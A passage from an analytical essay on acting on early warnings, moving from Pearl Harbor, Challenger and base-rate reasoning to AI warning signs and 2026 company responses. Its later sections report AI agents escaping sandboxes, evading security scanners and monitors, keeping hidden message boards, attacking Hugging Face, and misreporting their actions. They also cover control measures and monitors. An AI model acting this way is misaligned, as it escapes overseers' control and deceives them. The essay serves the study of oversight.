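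Acting on an ambiguous warning can also make things worse. On 27 November 1941, Washington warned its commanders in Hawaii that war might be close. General Walter Short, who led the army there, thought the main danger was sabotage by local residents, so he had aircraft parked close together where guards could protect them. This made them easier to destroy from the air.

Later experiments support Wohlstetter's point about hindsight. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about an obscure historical conflict and estimate how likely each of several outcomes had been. People who had been told that a particular outcome occurred rated it more likely than people who had not been told, even though he asked them to ignore what they knew. An investigator who reads old files after a disaster is similarly prone to overestimate how likely it had looked beforehand.

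To judge a warning fairly, investigators also need to look at similar warnings after which nothing happened. The Honolulu message should have alarmed people if Tokyo's requests for information about a port usually came before an attack, but it was weak evidence if Tokyo had sent dozens of similar requests about other ports and attacked none of them.

### When a doubtful alarm is worth acting on

Suppose that the hospital group's deliveries become irregular before 80% of serious shortages, but also in 10% of months that no shortage follows. Shortages follow 1% of months. In 10,000 such months across many hospitals, we should expect these results:

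| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage follows | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No shortage follows | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 alarms come before a shortage, so the chance of a shortage after an alarm is 7.5%. Many people would guess about 80%, because they confuse this with the chance of an alarm before a shortage. The alarm is still informative, since it raises the chance of a shortage from 1% to 7.5%, while its absence lowers the chance to about 0.2%.

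Whether to act depends on costs as well as probabilities. If an action costs C and would avert a loss of L, taking it lowers the expected cost when the probability of that loss is above C/L. For example, if an emergency order costs £1 million and would avert £20 million of harm, the hospital group should order whenever the chance of a shortage is above 5%. It should therefore act on the alarm, even though more than nine in ten alarms are false.

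Responding to every alarm over the 10,000 months would cost £1,070 million and prevent £1,600 million of harm, a gain of £530 million. Ordering every month would cost £10,000 million and prevent £2,000 million of harm. If the emergency order would prevent only half the harm, the threshold would rise to 10%, and the hospital should not order on this alarm alone.

The hospital group could look for a second sign before placing the expensive order. Suppose it also monitors complaints from the factory's other customers, and these are as accurate as the delivery records. If both signs are present, the chance of a shortage is about 39%. This calculation assumes that nothing other than a shortage makes the two signs tend to occur together. If a dock strike delayed everyone's deliveries, the complaints would add almost no information. The hospital group can combine the cost-loss rule with Ansoff's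 graded responses by making phone calls after one sign, when the chance is 7.5%, and placing the expensive order after both, when it is 39%.

Under deep uncertainty, nobody knows whether the base rate is 1%. But with the same alarm and a threshold of 5%, acting is worthwhile whenever the base rate is above about 0.65%, so the managers need only agree on whether it exceeds that figure. When the possible loss is enormous, the threshold becomes tiny and almost any alarm seems to justify acting. A catastrophic scenario creates the same difficulty for the minimax regret rule. In such cases, people should look especially hard at the harm the action itself might do.

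A false alarm can cause serious harm. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a military base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm. The intruder was probably a bear, according to Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993). At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault triggered the wrong alarm, and pilots prepared to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons until someone stopped them on the runway.

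Repeated false alarms can also make people ignore the next warning. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. These areas may have differed in other, unmeasured ways, but the result suggests that forecasters should consider how much trust a false alarm could lose when they decide whether to issue a warning.

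### Whether there is time to act

A warning is useful only if people have time to recognise it, decide what to do and act. Suppose the hospital group gets its first warning six months before a drug shortage. If its pharmacists need one month to recognise the pattern, its managers need two months to decide and a new supplier needs four months to deliver, the drug will arrive a month too late. A more accurate alarm would not help unless it also came earlier.

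If the hospital responded to the first irregular delivery instead of waiting for several, it would probably have more false alarms. If the earlier alarm still came before 80% of shortages but also in 20% of ordinary months, the chance of a shortage after an alarm would fall to about 3.9%. That is below the 5% threshold, so the £1 million order would no longer be worthwhile. The hospital could still justify spending up to about £780,000 on a response that averted the same £20 million loss.

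Shortening the response may be cheaper than improving the alarm. The hospital could, in advance, approve a second supplier and decide who can place an emergency order. If this cut the managers' decision time from two months to one week, the new supplies would arrive in time even with the same alarm.

The attack on Pearl Harbor shows why readiness matters. Two radar operators saw a large group of aircraft approaching about 50 minutes before the bombing began. An officer told them not to worry, because he was expecting American bombers from California. If he had recognised the danger, he could have warned the ships and anti-aircraft crews. But most of the army's aircraft were on four hours' notice, so few could have taken off in time.

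### Statistical signs of a sudden shift

Some scientists have looked for warnings that don't depend on anyone noticing something strange. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued that systems as different as lakes, climates and financial markets may show similar statistical signs before they pass a threshold.

The main sign is critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches certain kinds of threshold. A ball in a steep bowl quickly rolls back to the bottom after a nudge. As the bowl becomes shallower, the ball returns more slowly, and eventually a small nudge can send it over the edge. In a lake, the disturbance might be a storm that stirs up mud, and the sudden shift might be from clear water to thick algae.

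The simplest model of this is a first-order process:

xₜ₊₁ = αxₜ + εₜ

Here xₜ is the system's distance from its normal state at time t, α is the share of that distance left after one step, and εₜ is a new random shock with variance σ². A disturbance shrinks by half in one step if α is 0.5, and in between six and seven steps if α is 0.9. In this model, α is also the autocorrelation between one observation and the next, so successive observations become more alike as recovery slows.

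The variance rises too, because old disturbances are still present when new ones arrive. A stable variance V satisfies V = α²V + σ², so V = σ²/(1 − α²). When α rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance almost quadruples, from 1.33σ² to 5.26σ², even though the shocks are no bigger.

There is some good experimental evidence for this. For *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added largemouth bass to a Michigan lake until predatory fish dominated its food web. They detected warning signs more than a year before the change was complete, using a similar lake nearby for comparison. But they manipulated only one lake, knew which change they were causing, and took frequent measurements.

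Researchers have more often studied historical records of systems that had already changed. Vasilis Dakos and colleagues (2008) found signs of slowing down before eight abrupt ancient climate changes. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings criticised such studies in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012). A prosecutor commits this fallacy if she argues that a suspect must be guilty because only one person in 10,000 would match a blood sample by chance. In a city of a million people, about 100 would match by chance. Similarly, researchers who find a warning before most known shifts still don't know how often the same pattern appears when no shift follows.

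Boettiger and Hastings also showed that choosing records because they contain a shift can create apparent warnings. They simulated systems that were not approaching a threshold but occasionally changed state by chance. Rising variance and autocorrelation appeared more often in the runs that had changed than in the full set of simulations. One reason is that a system that comes close to changing state by chance tends to stay there for a while before it changes. The criticism applies much less to the lake experiment, because Carpenter and colleagues chose the lake before any shift had occurred.

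Some shifts give no statistical warning. A large enough shock can push a healthy system past its threshold, as an unexpected embargo can do to an oil market. Conditions can also change too quickly for anyone to measure a slower recovery, and some kinds of threshold produce no slowing. False alarms are also possible, because variance rises when shocks become larger.

Short records make the signs hard to detect. With 20 yearly observations, an estimate of α has a standard error of about 0.19 when its true value is 0.5, so an analyst could easily get 0.7 and think the system was slowing down. These methods are most promising where people can measure the same quantity many times before a slow change reaches its threshold. New technologies rarely have such a record, and even a clear warning would not show when the shift would happen.

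### Near misses and the Challenger accident

Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are usually more common than accidents, so people can learn from them sooner. Suppose a safety barrier works nine times out of ten. On average, it will prevent nine accidents before it fails. Engineers could treat those nine near misses as evidence that the danger keeps arising or that the barrier works. If they consider only the second interpretation, they will grow more confident with each near miss until the barrier fails.

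People often treat near misses as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. Participants rated a manager whose mission escaped disaster only by luck almost as highly as one whose mission went smoothly, and more highly than one who made the same decisions but was unlucky.

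The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed, letting hot gas escape. Engineers had known about damage to such rings since the shuttle program's second flight in 1981.

Sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains how damage to the space shuttle's O-rings came to seem normal. The original design assumed that hot gas would not damage the rings. When it did, engineers calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal the joint, and that a second ring would provide a backup. They classified the risk as acceptable, and the flights continued. When another ring was damaged, they had come to expect it. Vaughan called this gradual process the "normalization of deviance". She argued that managers mostly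 followed NASA's rules, so stricter obedience might not have prevented the accident.

The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA's managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's own managers overruled them. The discussion focused on flights with damaged rings, some of which had taken place in cool weather and others in warm. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. Rings had been damaged on all four flights with joint temperatures of 17°C or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance of damage on all four of the coldest flights would be about 1 in 300.

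That figure slightly exaggerates the evidence, because an investigator who looks for patterns after an accident can always find some. But the engineers had suspected the cold before the accident, after a cold flight in January 1985 had caused some of the worst damage. Tests had also shown that cold rubber was slow to spring back into shape. The engineers had much more than a vague sense of threat, and were at least at Ansoff's second level and close to the third.

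NASA could have decided in 1981 to stop flying after any further O-ring damage until engineers had redesigned the joint. Setting that trigger in advance would have made it harder for managers to move the limit a little after each flight. But the shuttle had hundreds of other parts whose failure could destroy it, and a similar rule for each of them might have grounded it permanently. Vaughan's study cannot show how many of the other problems NASA accepted were harmless.

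A second accident makes her explanation more convincing. Foam had fallen from the shuttle's external fuel tank on many flights, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. In January 2003 a piece of foam damaged Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven on board. The investigators compared the accident with the loss of Challenger.

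### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying how aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station did dangerous work with few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe summarised the common practices in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). People in these organisations look for small failures, resist simple explanations, pay close attention to front-line work and prepare to recover from mistakes. In an emergency, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, whatever their rank.

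On the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted all the aircraft in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day, the officers praised the sailor at a formal ceremony. Diverting the aircraft was expensive, but other sailors learned that they could report a mistake without being punished.

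Civil aviation achieves something similar across many organisations. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from American pilots, controllers and others. People who report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. NASA does not regulate the airlines, so people can more easily trust it with their mistakes. However, the number of reports is a poor measure of the accident rate, because it can rise when people become more willing to report as well as when flying becomes more dangerous.

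It is hard to tell how much these practices improve safety. Researchers chose the organisations because they seemed reliable, without systematically comparing them with similar ones that had more accidents. Sagan examined near misses involving American nuclear weapons, where we would expect the practices to be strong. He found that people sometimes hid or explained away failures to protect their units, and that safety devices caused some dangerous incidents, as the alarm at Volk Field did.

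The practices also suit some technologies better than others. A carrier's crew trains constantly, knows roughly what normal operations look like and can stop work within minutes. People using a new technology may not know which small failures matter. They can still encourage reporting but will have to sort through more false alarms.

### "Late lessons from early warnings"

Societies also receive warnings about products and chemicals, often many years before governments respond. The European Environment Agency studied 14 such cases in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) and added more in a second volume in 2013. In the asbestos case, a British factory inspector named Lucy Deane reported in 1898 that the dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban the last widely used type of asbestos until 1999.

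The agency used these cases to support the precautionary principle, under which governments may act before anyone has proved a harm. Critics objected that almost all the warnings it chose had turned out to be right. A reader of 14 such stories will conclude that governments should heed warnings sooner, just as a reader of the Pearl Harbor files will conclude that someone should have seen the attack coming. The editors had looked for cases in which precaution proved unnecessary, and had invited industry representatives to suggest some, but found none they considered suitable.

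The second volume tried to answer this objection. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that people had called false alarms and found only four in which regulators had clearly acted unnecessarily. Those cases concerned a US swine flu vaccination programme, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. In most of the other cases, the risk had been real, scientists had not yet settled the question, or no regulator had acted on the alarm.

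This is good evidence that critics of regulation often call something a false alarm too quickly. But four in 88, or about 5%, is not the rate of false alarms among all warnings, because the 88 were only cases that somebody had already called false alarms. Hansen and Tickner also counted only cases that led to regulation, so a warning about a harmless chemical that governments ignored would not be among their four, even though it is a false alarm in the ordinary sense.

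To estimate the real rate, researchers would need to record warnings when people make them and check years later which were right. AI incident databases could eventually help. Even then, some warnings would be impossible to classify. If a government responds to a warning and the harm never occurs, researchers may be unable to tell whether the response worked or there was never any danger.

The 1976 swine flu scare in America was a clear false alarm. In February a soldier died of the virus at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came, and stopped in December after some of them had developed a rare nerve disorder. Preparing was reasonable given what was known in February, since vaccine takes months to make and a later start could have been too late. But in a 1978 study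 for the American government, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for treating making the vaccine and using it as a single decision. Officials could have made the vaccine at once and stored it until the virus appeared somewhere else.

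## Warning signs in advanced AI and who acts on them

People watching for warning signs in AI first have to decide which of hundreds of test results, research papers and accidents bear on the danger they care about, whereas officials watching for swine flu in 1976 already knew what to count. A useful indicator can be measured and changes before the harm occurs, and that change should make some action more sensible than it was before.

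Different decisions need different indicators. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments can adjust employment programmes to job losses they observe, but should base security measures on what AI systems can do. They also propose that planners revise any scenario that assumes slow progress if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

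### The canaries method

Experts could name dozens of milestones like these, too many for anyone to watch closely. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose choosing the ones that many later milestones depend on. They call these "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of bad air.

The method starts with an event that people want to be warned about. Researchers ask experts which limits today's AI would have to overcome before that event could happen, and each expert answers only from first-hand knowledge. A machine-learning researcher describes the limits of the methods she uses every day, and a psychologist describes human abilities that machines lack. Overcoming each limit becomes a milestone. The experts then draw arrows between the milestones, where an arrow from A to B means progress on A allows further progress on B. They debate the arrows and vote if they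 cannot agree. The canaries, or warning signs, are the milestones with many outgoing arrows, plus any bottleneck on the only route to something important.

One of their two illustrations is about AI that manipulates voters. The other is about high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that matches an average adult at the mental skills needed for paid work. In earlier interviews, 25 experts from fields including computer science and neuroscience had said what was holding machine learning back. Cremer and Whittlestone turned the answers into milestones, drew the arrows themselves and found three candidates:

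- Variable binding is the ability to form abstract representations with slots that different things can fill, as any number can stand for x. They thought that grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory depended on it.
- Flexible memory is the ability to store knowledge, recognise when it applies and reuse it. They thought a system would need it to keep learning, to learn from changing data and to revise old interpretations.
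- Positing unobservables is the ability to reason about things that a scene does not show, such as somebody's intentions.

How many others a milestone leads to depends on how finely the experts divide them. Among the milestones named here, variable binding leads directly to four others and to three more through flexible memory, which makes it the obvious one to watch. But if the experts replaced mathematical reasoning with algebra, geometry and proof, variable binding would gain two arrows on the map even though nothing about AI had changed. Cremer and Whittlestone present their map only as an illustration and accept that such maps will need revision as people learn more.

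A bigger problem is that none of the three canaries came with a test. By September 2026 AI had solved every problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier. Either the models had acquired variable binding, or mathematical reasoning never depended on it. Since nobody agreed in 2021 on what would count as variable binding, people can still argue for either explanation. Anyone who wants to use a canary as a trigger should write the test first.

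The method also depends on a delay between a canary and the development it warns of. Cremer and Whittlestone hoped that citizens as well as experts would use this time to debate the technology, but they concede that some canaries could lead to very rapid progress. They also warn that a good map of milestones might speed up AI by showing researchers what to work on. They favour a low bar for calling something a canary, because watching a false one does much less harm than missing a real one. A low bar is reasonable for deciding what to watch, but false alarms do more harm once people act on them.

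### Who sees each signal first

Most of the signals that people monitor today appear first inside the companies that build the models.

| Signal | Who sees it first | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | The developer and any testers it invites | Other testers, once they have access |
| Share of AI research done by AI | The developer | Almost nobody outside |
| Incidents inside a company | Staff who run or monitor the model | Investigators the company invites, and regulators where the law requires a report |
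| Incidents that harm outsiders | Often the victims | Journalists and researchers, if the victims or the developer publish evidence |

Capability tests fail when models become too good for them. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has the same problem. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16. The trigger that Sarma and colleagues proposed is a project of two working weeks, or about 80 hours, so METR's current tasks cannot show when AI reaches it. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from 16 to 80 hours in about nine months, and METR could not reliably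 measure most of that growth.

Companies' own measures of AI research give earlier information, but outsiders have to take them on trust. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*). Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. If the share kept rising by about four percentage points a month, it would pass half in February 2027. If it kept growing by the same factor each month, it would have passed half about five weeks after the August measurement. Two data points cannot show which projection is more accurate. Leading work under human supervision also may not amount to substantially automating it.

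OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached a milestone it had set itself, an "automated research intern". Nobody can compare the two companies' claims, because each defined its own measure. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid progress, and think the companies are best placed to track it. But a company that shares such figures may help its competitors or attract regulators. Sarma and colleagues suggest an industry agreement or an information exchange arranged by governments.

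Incident databases are more open but slower. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that uses machine learning to find and classify incidents in news reports. In *Steering AI's Future*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) present it as a source of weak signals but admit that, because it relies on the media, it is probably incomplete and possibly unrepresentative. The OECD planned to accept reports from the public and add court rulings, and is developing a common format for reports.

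Databases built from news reports can lag well behind events. According to OpenAI, one of its agents left the first note for other agents in the Hugging Face attack on 12 May. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, so such a database could not have included it for the first nine weeks. As with pilots' safety reports, a rising number of recorded incidents may also mean only that journalists are covering more of them.

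Laws that require companies to report incidents should help, since they don't depend on journalists. California's law on frontier AI has been in force since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. However, these laws define an incident mainly by the harm it causes, so they may not cover near misses, which give people time to act. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, killed and injured nobody. In California it would probably count only if officials decided that the agents had deceived their developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

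### Commitments that tie a trigger to an action

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular action if a particular thing happens. A developer might promise that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it will not release the model without safeguards that block such help. As Mengesha and colleagues explain, the developer doesn't have to predict when a model will gain this ability. It only has to test for the ability often enough and have the safeguards ready.

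The trigger for building safeguards needs some margin. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months on some scale and the safeguards take eight months to build. The developer has to start building them when the ability is at a quarter of the dangerous level. If the developer tests only every four months, it may learn that the ability has reached a given level one doubling late, so the trigger should be at an eighth of the dangerous level.

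Several AI companies have voluntarily adopted such commitments. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the companies' thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. They expect commercial pressure to override most voluntary restraint, and want governments to verify and enforce the commitments.

Governments also need their own commitments. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers in a data centre. Officials can already ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge, whom it should consult, and whether it has the legal power to make the data centre shut the model down. Finding that no agency has that power would be useful, and it doesn't require a forecast.

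### What companies did in 2026

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the best-known if-then commitments, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Although one company's pause may achieve little if a less careful rival carries on, the exception covers the cases in which the promise mattered most, because companies are most tempted to skip safeguards when a rival is close.

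When Anthropic saw problems, it halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The company was free to decide how long these measures lasted.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework links levels of dangerous ability to safeguards. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It extended monitoring from training and evaluations to every use of Astra with tools, and suspended many tasks until it could move them to more secure systems.

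On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the designation, its first at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 3 September OpenAI began its restricted release of Astra.

This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company acting on an if-then commitment. OpenAI acted when it could no longer rule out the danger, without waiting for proof. But its response was to add safeguards, and the company itself judged them good enough for release 27 days after the first announcement.

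The training pause in August depended less on a trigger set in advance. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes it to the Hugging Face incident and the early results on Astra. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. The response was public, and the new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of the amount it monitored. Even so, OpenAI conceded that it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework.

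In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and faulty settings that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

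The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had described weaknesses they found in a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. By then the company had also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

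OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is different because it came before the model caused any public harm. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (InfoCity, 2026), a Russian-language summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, adds that the model misreported what it had done more often than the previous version did, started tasks without permission, and tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said that the model did not quite meet the company's bar.

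OpenAI's own tests led it to give up a release that it could have sold. It still intends to train the same base further and use it for later models in the series. If it trains the model until it passes the tests that stopped the release, a pass will be weaker evidence than it would have been the first time, so OpenAI will need new tests that played no part in the training. It also plans to research the causes.

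### What counts as heeding a warning

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier pause, which the company disclosed only afterwards. It had given some staff a model that could work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In one task, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the task's public instructions asked for them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated computer it was working on, and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. In another task, the model disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it, and openly stated that purpose.

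OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained this one to do better. It also built a monitor that examines a whole session, because steps that look harmless individually can be harmful together. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more bad behaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

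OpenAI appears to have heeded the warning in correcting that model, but it had not protected all the other places where a similar model could do the same thing. On 20 July, the day it published the account, its investigators connected its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Like the earlier model, those agents had kept going when they should have stopped and had escaped their restrictions. OpenAI later explained that its monitoring had concentrated on internal use and its most advanced training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

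OpenAI's response to another warning was weaker. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. On 4 July agents overloaded a shared software service and it stopped working. The security team blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' message board. The leaders of this response did not know the board existed. OpenAI restarted the evaluations. By 8 July the agents had built a new board, and three days later they broke into Hugging Face.

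Someone noticed the danger both times, so the more useful questions are whether the warning reached a person with the authority to act and whether that person looked for the same cause elsewhere. The observation from May apparently did not reach such a person, while the earlier warning led to a pause but apparently not to a search for the same cause elsewhere. Outsiders know about both cases only because OpenAI chose to publish them, and other companies may have kept similar cases private.

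### The argument that warnings need a mature theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, think that better communication would not solve the problem. By superintelligence they mean AI that is far more capable than people at almost every mental task. Their essay *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* makes an argument that we can set out in five premises:

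1. A warning prevents harm only if people can tell what it means and know what to do about it.
2. To do that for a system entering conditions nobody has tested, people need a mature theory of how it will change.
3. Nobody has such a theory of AI minds. Researchers cannot say how an AI's drives will shift as it becomes more capable or gains the ability to alter itself.
4. Engineers usually develop such theories by trial and error. Early submarines often flooded or exploded.
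5. Humanity would not survive the first serious failure of a superintelligence, so it could not learn from it.

They conclude that people will see warnings about superintelligence but will not be able to use them well in time. In laboratory experiments, for example, some current models have tried to kill their operators, and researchers cannot tell how much the models were planning and how much they were acting out a familiar story about AI. An engineer who dismisses such results may be right most of the time, but one mistake could be fatal. Models may also stop showing this behaviour when they recognise that they are being tested.

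Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to OceanGate, which took tourists to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. The company told critics that sensors on the hull would warn of a failure. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at OceanGate treated this as an emergency. A few more deep dives went well, but in June 2023 the hull imploded, killing all five people on board.

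The OceanGate case supports their argument less neatly than they suggest. In January 2018 the company's director of marine operations warned that repeated dives could damage the hull and that it could fail within milliseconds. He refused to authorise dives with people on board until someone had scanned the hull for flaws, and the company fired him. He could tell that the dives should stop without a complete theory of carbon fibre, which the company needed only because it wanted to continue.

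This exposes a gap in the second premise, because people need much less knowledge to stop than to continue safely. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this, since they want AI companies to stop. Their argument is strongest against a company that cites its monitoring as a reason to continue.

### Replies, and the evidence from 2026

People have often acted well on partial understanding. In 1747 James Lind, a British naval surgeon, gave pairs of sailors with scurvy different remedies, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered best. From 1795 the navy issued lemon juice and largely eliminated the disease, more than a century before chemists identified vitamin C.

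But the navy's later experience supports Yudkowsky and Soares. In the 1860s it switched from lemons to limes, which contain much less vitamin C. Steamships had shortened voyages by then, so hardly anyone noticed until scurvy struck a British Arctic expedition in 1875. The navy's remedy had worked under familiar conditions, but without a theory of why it worked, the navy could not tell which changes would make it fail.

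Researchers can study failures in present AI systems, as OpenAI did when it traced some bad behaviour to forgotten instructions and trained the model to remember them. OpenAI also said that Astra respected the limits of its tasks better than earlier models and made fewer misleading claims about its own abilities, according to a report in the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт, *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. Then GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its actions more often than the version before it. Tests caught the problem before release, but OpenAI evidently had no theory good enough to prevent it and still had to investigate the cause.

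Public incidents can also force people to act on warnings they had ignored. A bill to tighten American drug law was making little progress in Congress until 1962, when Americans learned that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The bill became law within months. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused training and extended its monitoring. The American government's response has been milder. On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, September 2026), though it is hard to say how much of this was a response to the incidents.

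Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that this works only if a survivable disaster comes first and resembles the fatal one. The 2026 incidents were survivable and revealed behaviour, such as escaping from sandboxes and evading scanners, that would be more dangerous in a more capable system. They are some evidence that AI systems currently produce usable warning signs, but they cannot show that this will continue once models are better at recognising tests and hiding what they do.

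Without a mature theory, OpenAI still stopped training twice and withheld a model. This counts against the strongest version of the argument, that warnings are useless without such a theory. The record on restarting is much less reassuring. After the August pause, a research model reached the internet within weeks. Before the October restart, OpenAI's agents found further ways out, and outside reviewers had not verified the company's fixes for the weaknesses they had reported. The missing theory matters most at a restart, because a company can stop when something looks wrong but needs to know that the danger has gone before it starts again. Companies could partly compensate by stating, before the next pause, what evidence would justify a restart and which outsiders must check it first.

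## Resilience and precaution

Scenarios, trials and monitoring will all miss some dangers. People can prepare for these dangers by making sure they can recover from many kinds of harm. They can also avoid activities that might cause harm too great to recover from. These two approaches compete for money, and for AI they often lead to opposite policies.

### Two meanings of resilience

Resilience is the capacity to absorb shocks of any kind and recover from them. Prevention stops a shock from happening, and robustness, as engineers use the word, means carrying on unchanged through a particular range of stresses. An upstream dam prevents most floods in a riverside town, and a two-metre wall makes the town's power station robust to floods below that height. If a three-metre flood comes, the town's resilience depends on whether it has mobile generators, people who can connect them, and neighbouring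 towns that can take in its patients.

Ecologists have used "resilience" for two different things. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, used "stability" for how quickly a system returns to normal, and "resilience" for how much disturbance it can absorb without turning into a different kind of system. Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, renamed these engineering resilience and ecological resilience, respectively.

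Suppose one hospital can restore its computers within an hour from a backup on the same network, but has to close if attackers also destroy the backup. Another needs two days, but its staff can work on paper for a month. The first has more engineering resilience and the second has more ecological resilience. A manager who measures only recovery time will prefer the quick backup, and in most years no attack will expose its weakness.

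Holling's best-known example is the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that kills huge numbers of trees in eastern Canada during occasional outbreaks. The forest is unstable, but it persists because the outbreaks make room for young trees. In the 1950s and 1960s, foresters sprayed insecticide to keep the trees alive. This protected the paper industry, which built more mills, but also left large areas of similar foliage for the budworm to eat. Holling thought the forest and the economy had become vulnerable to a worse outbreak than any before.

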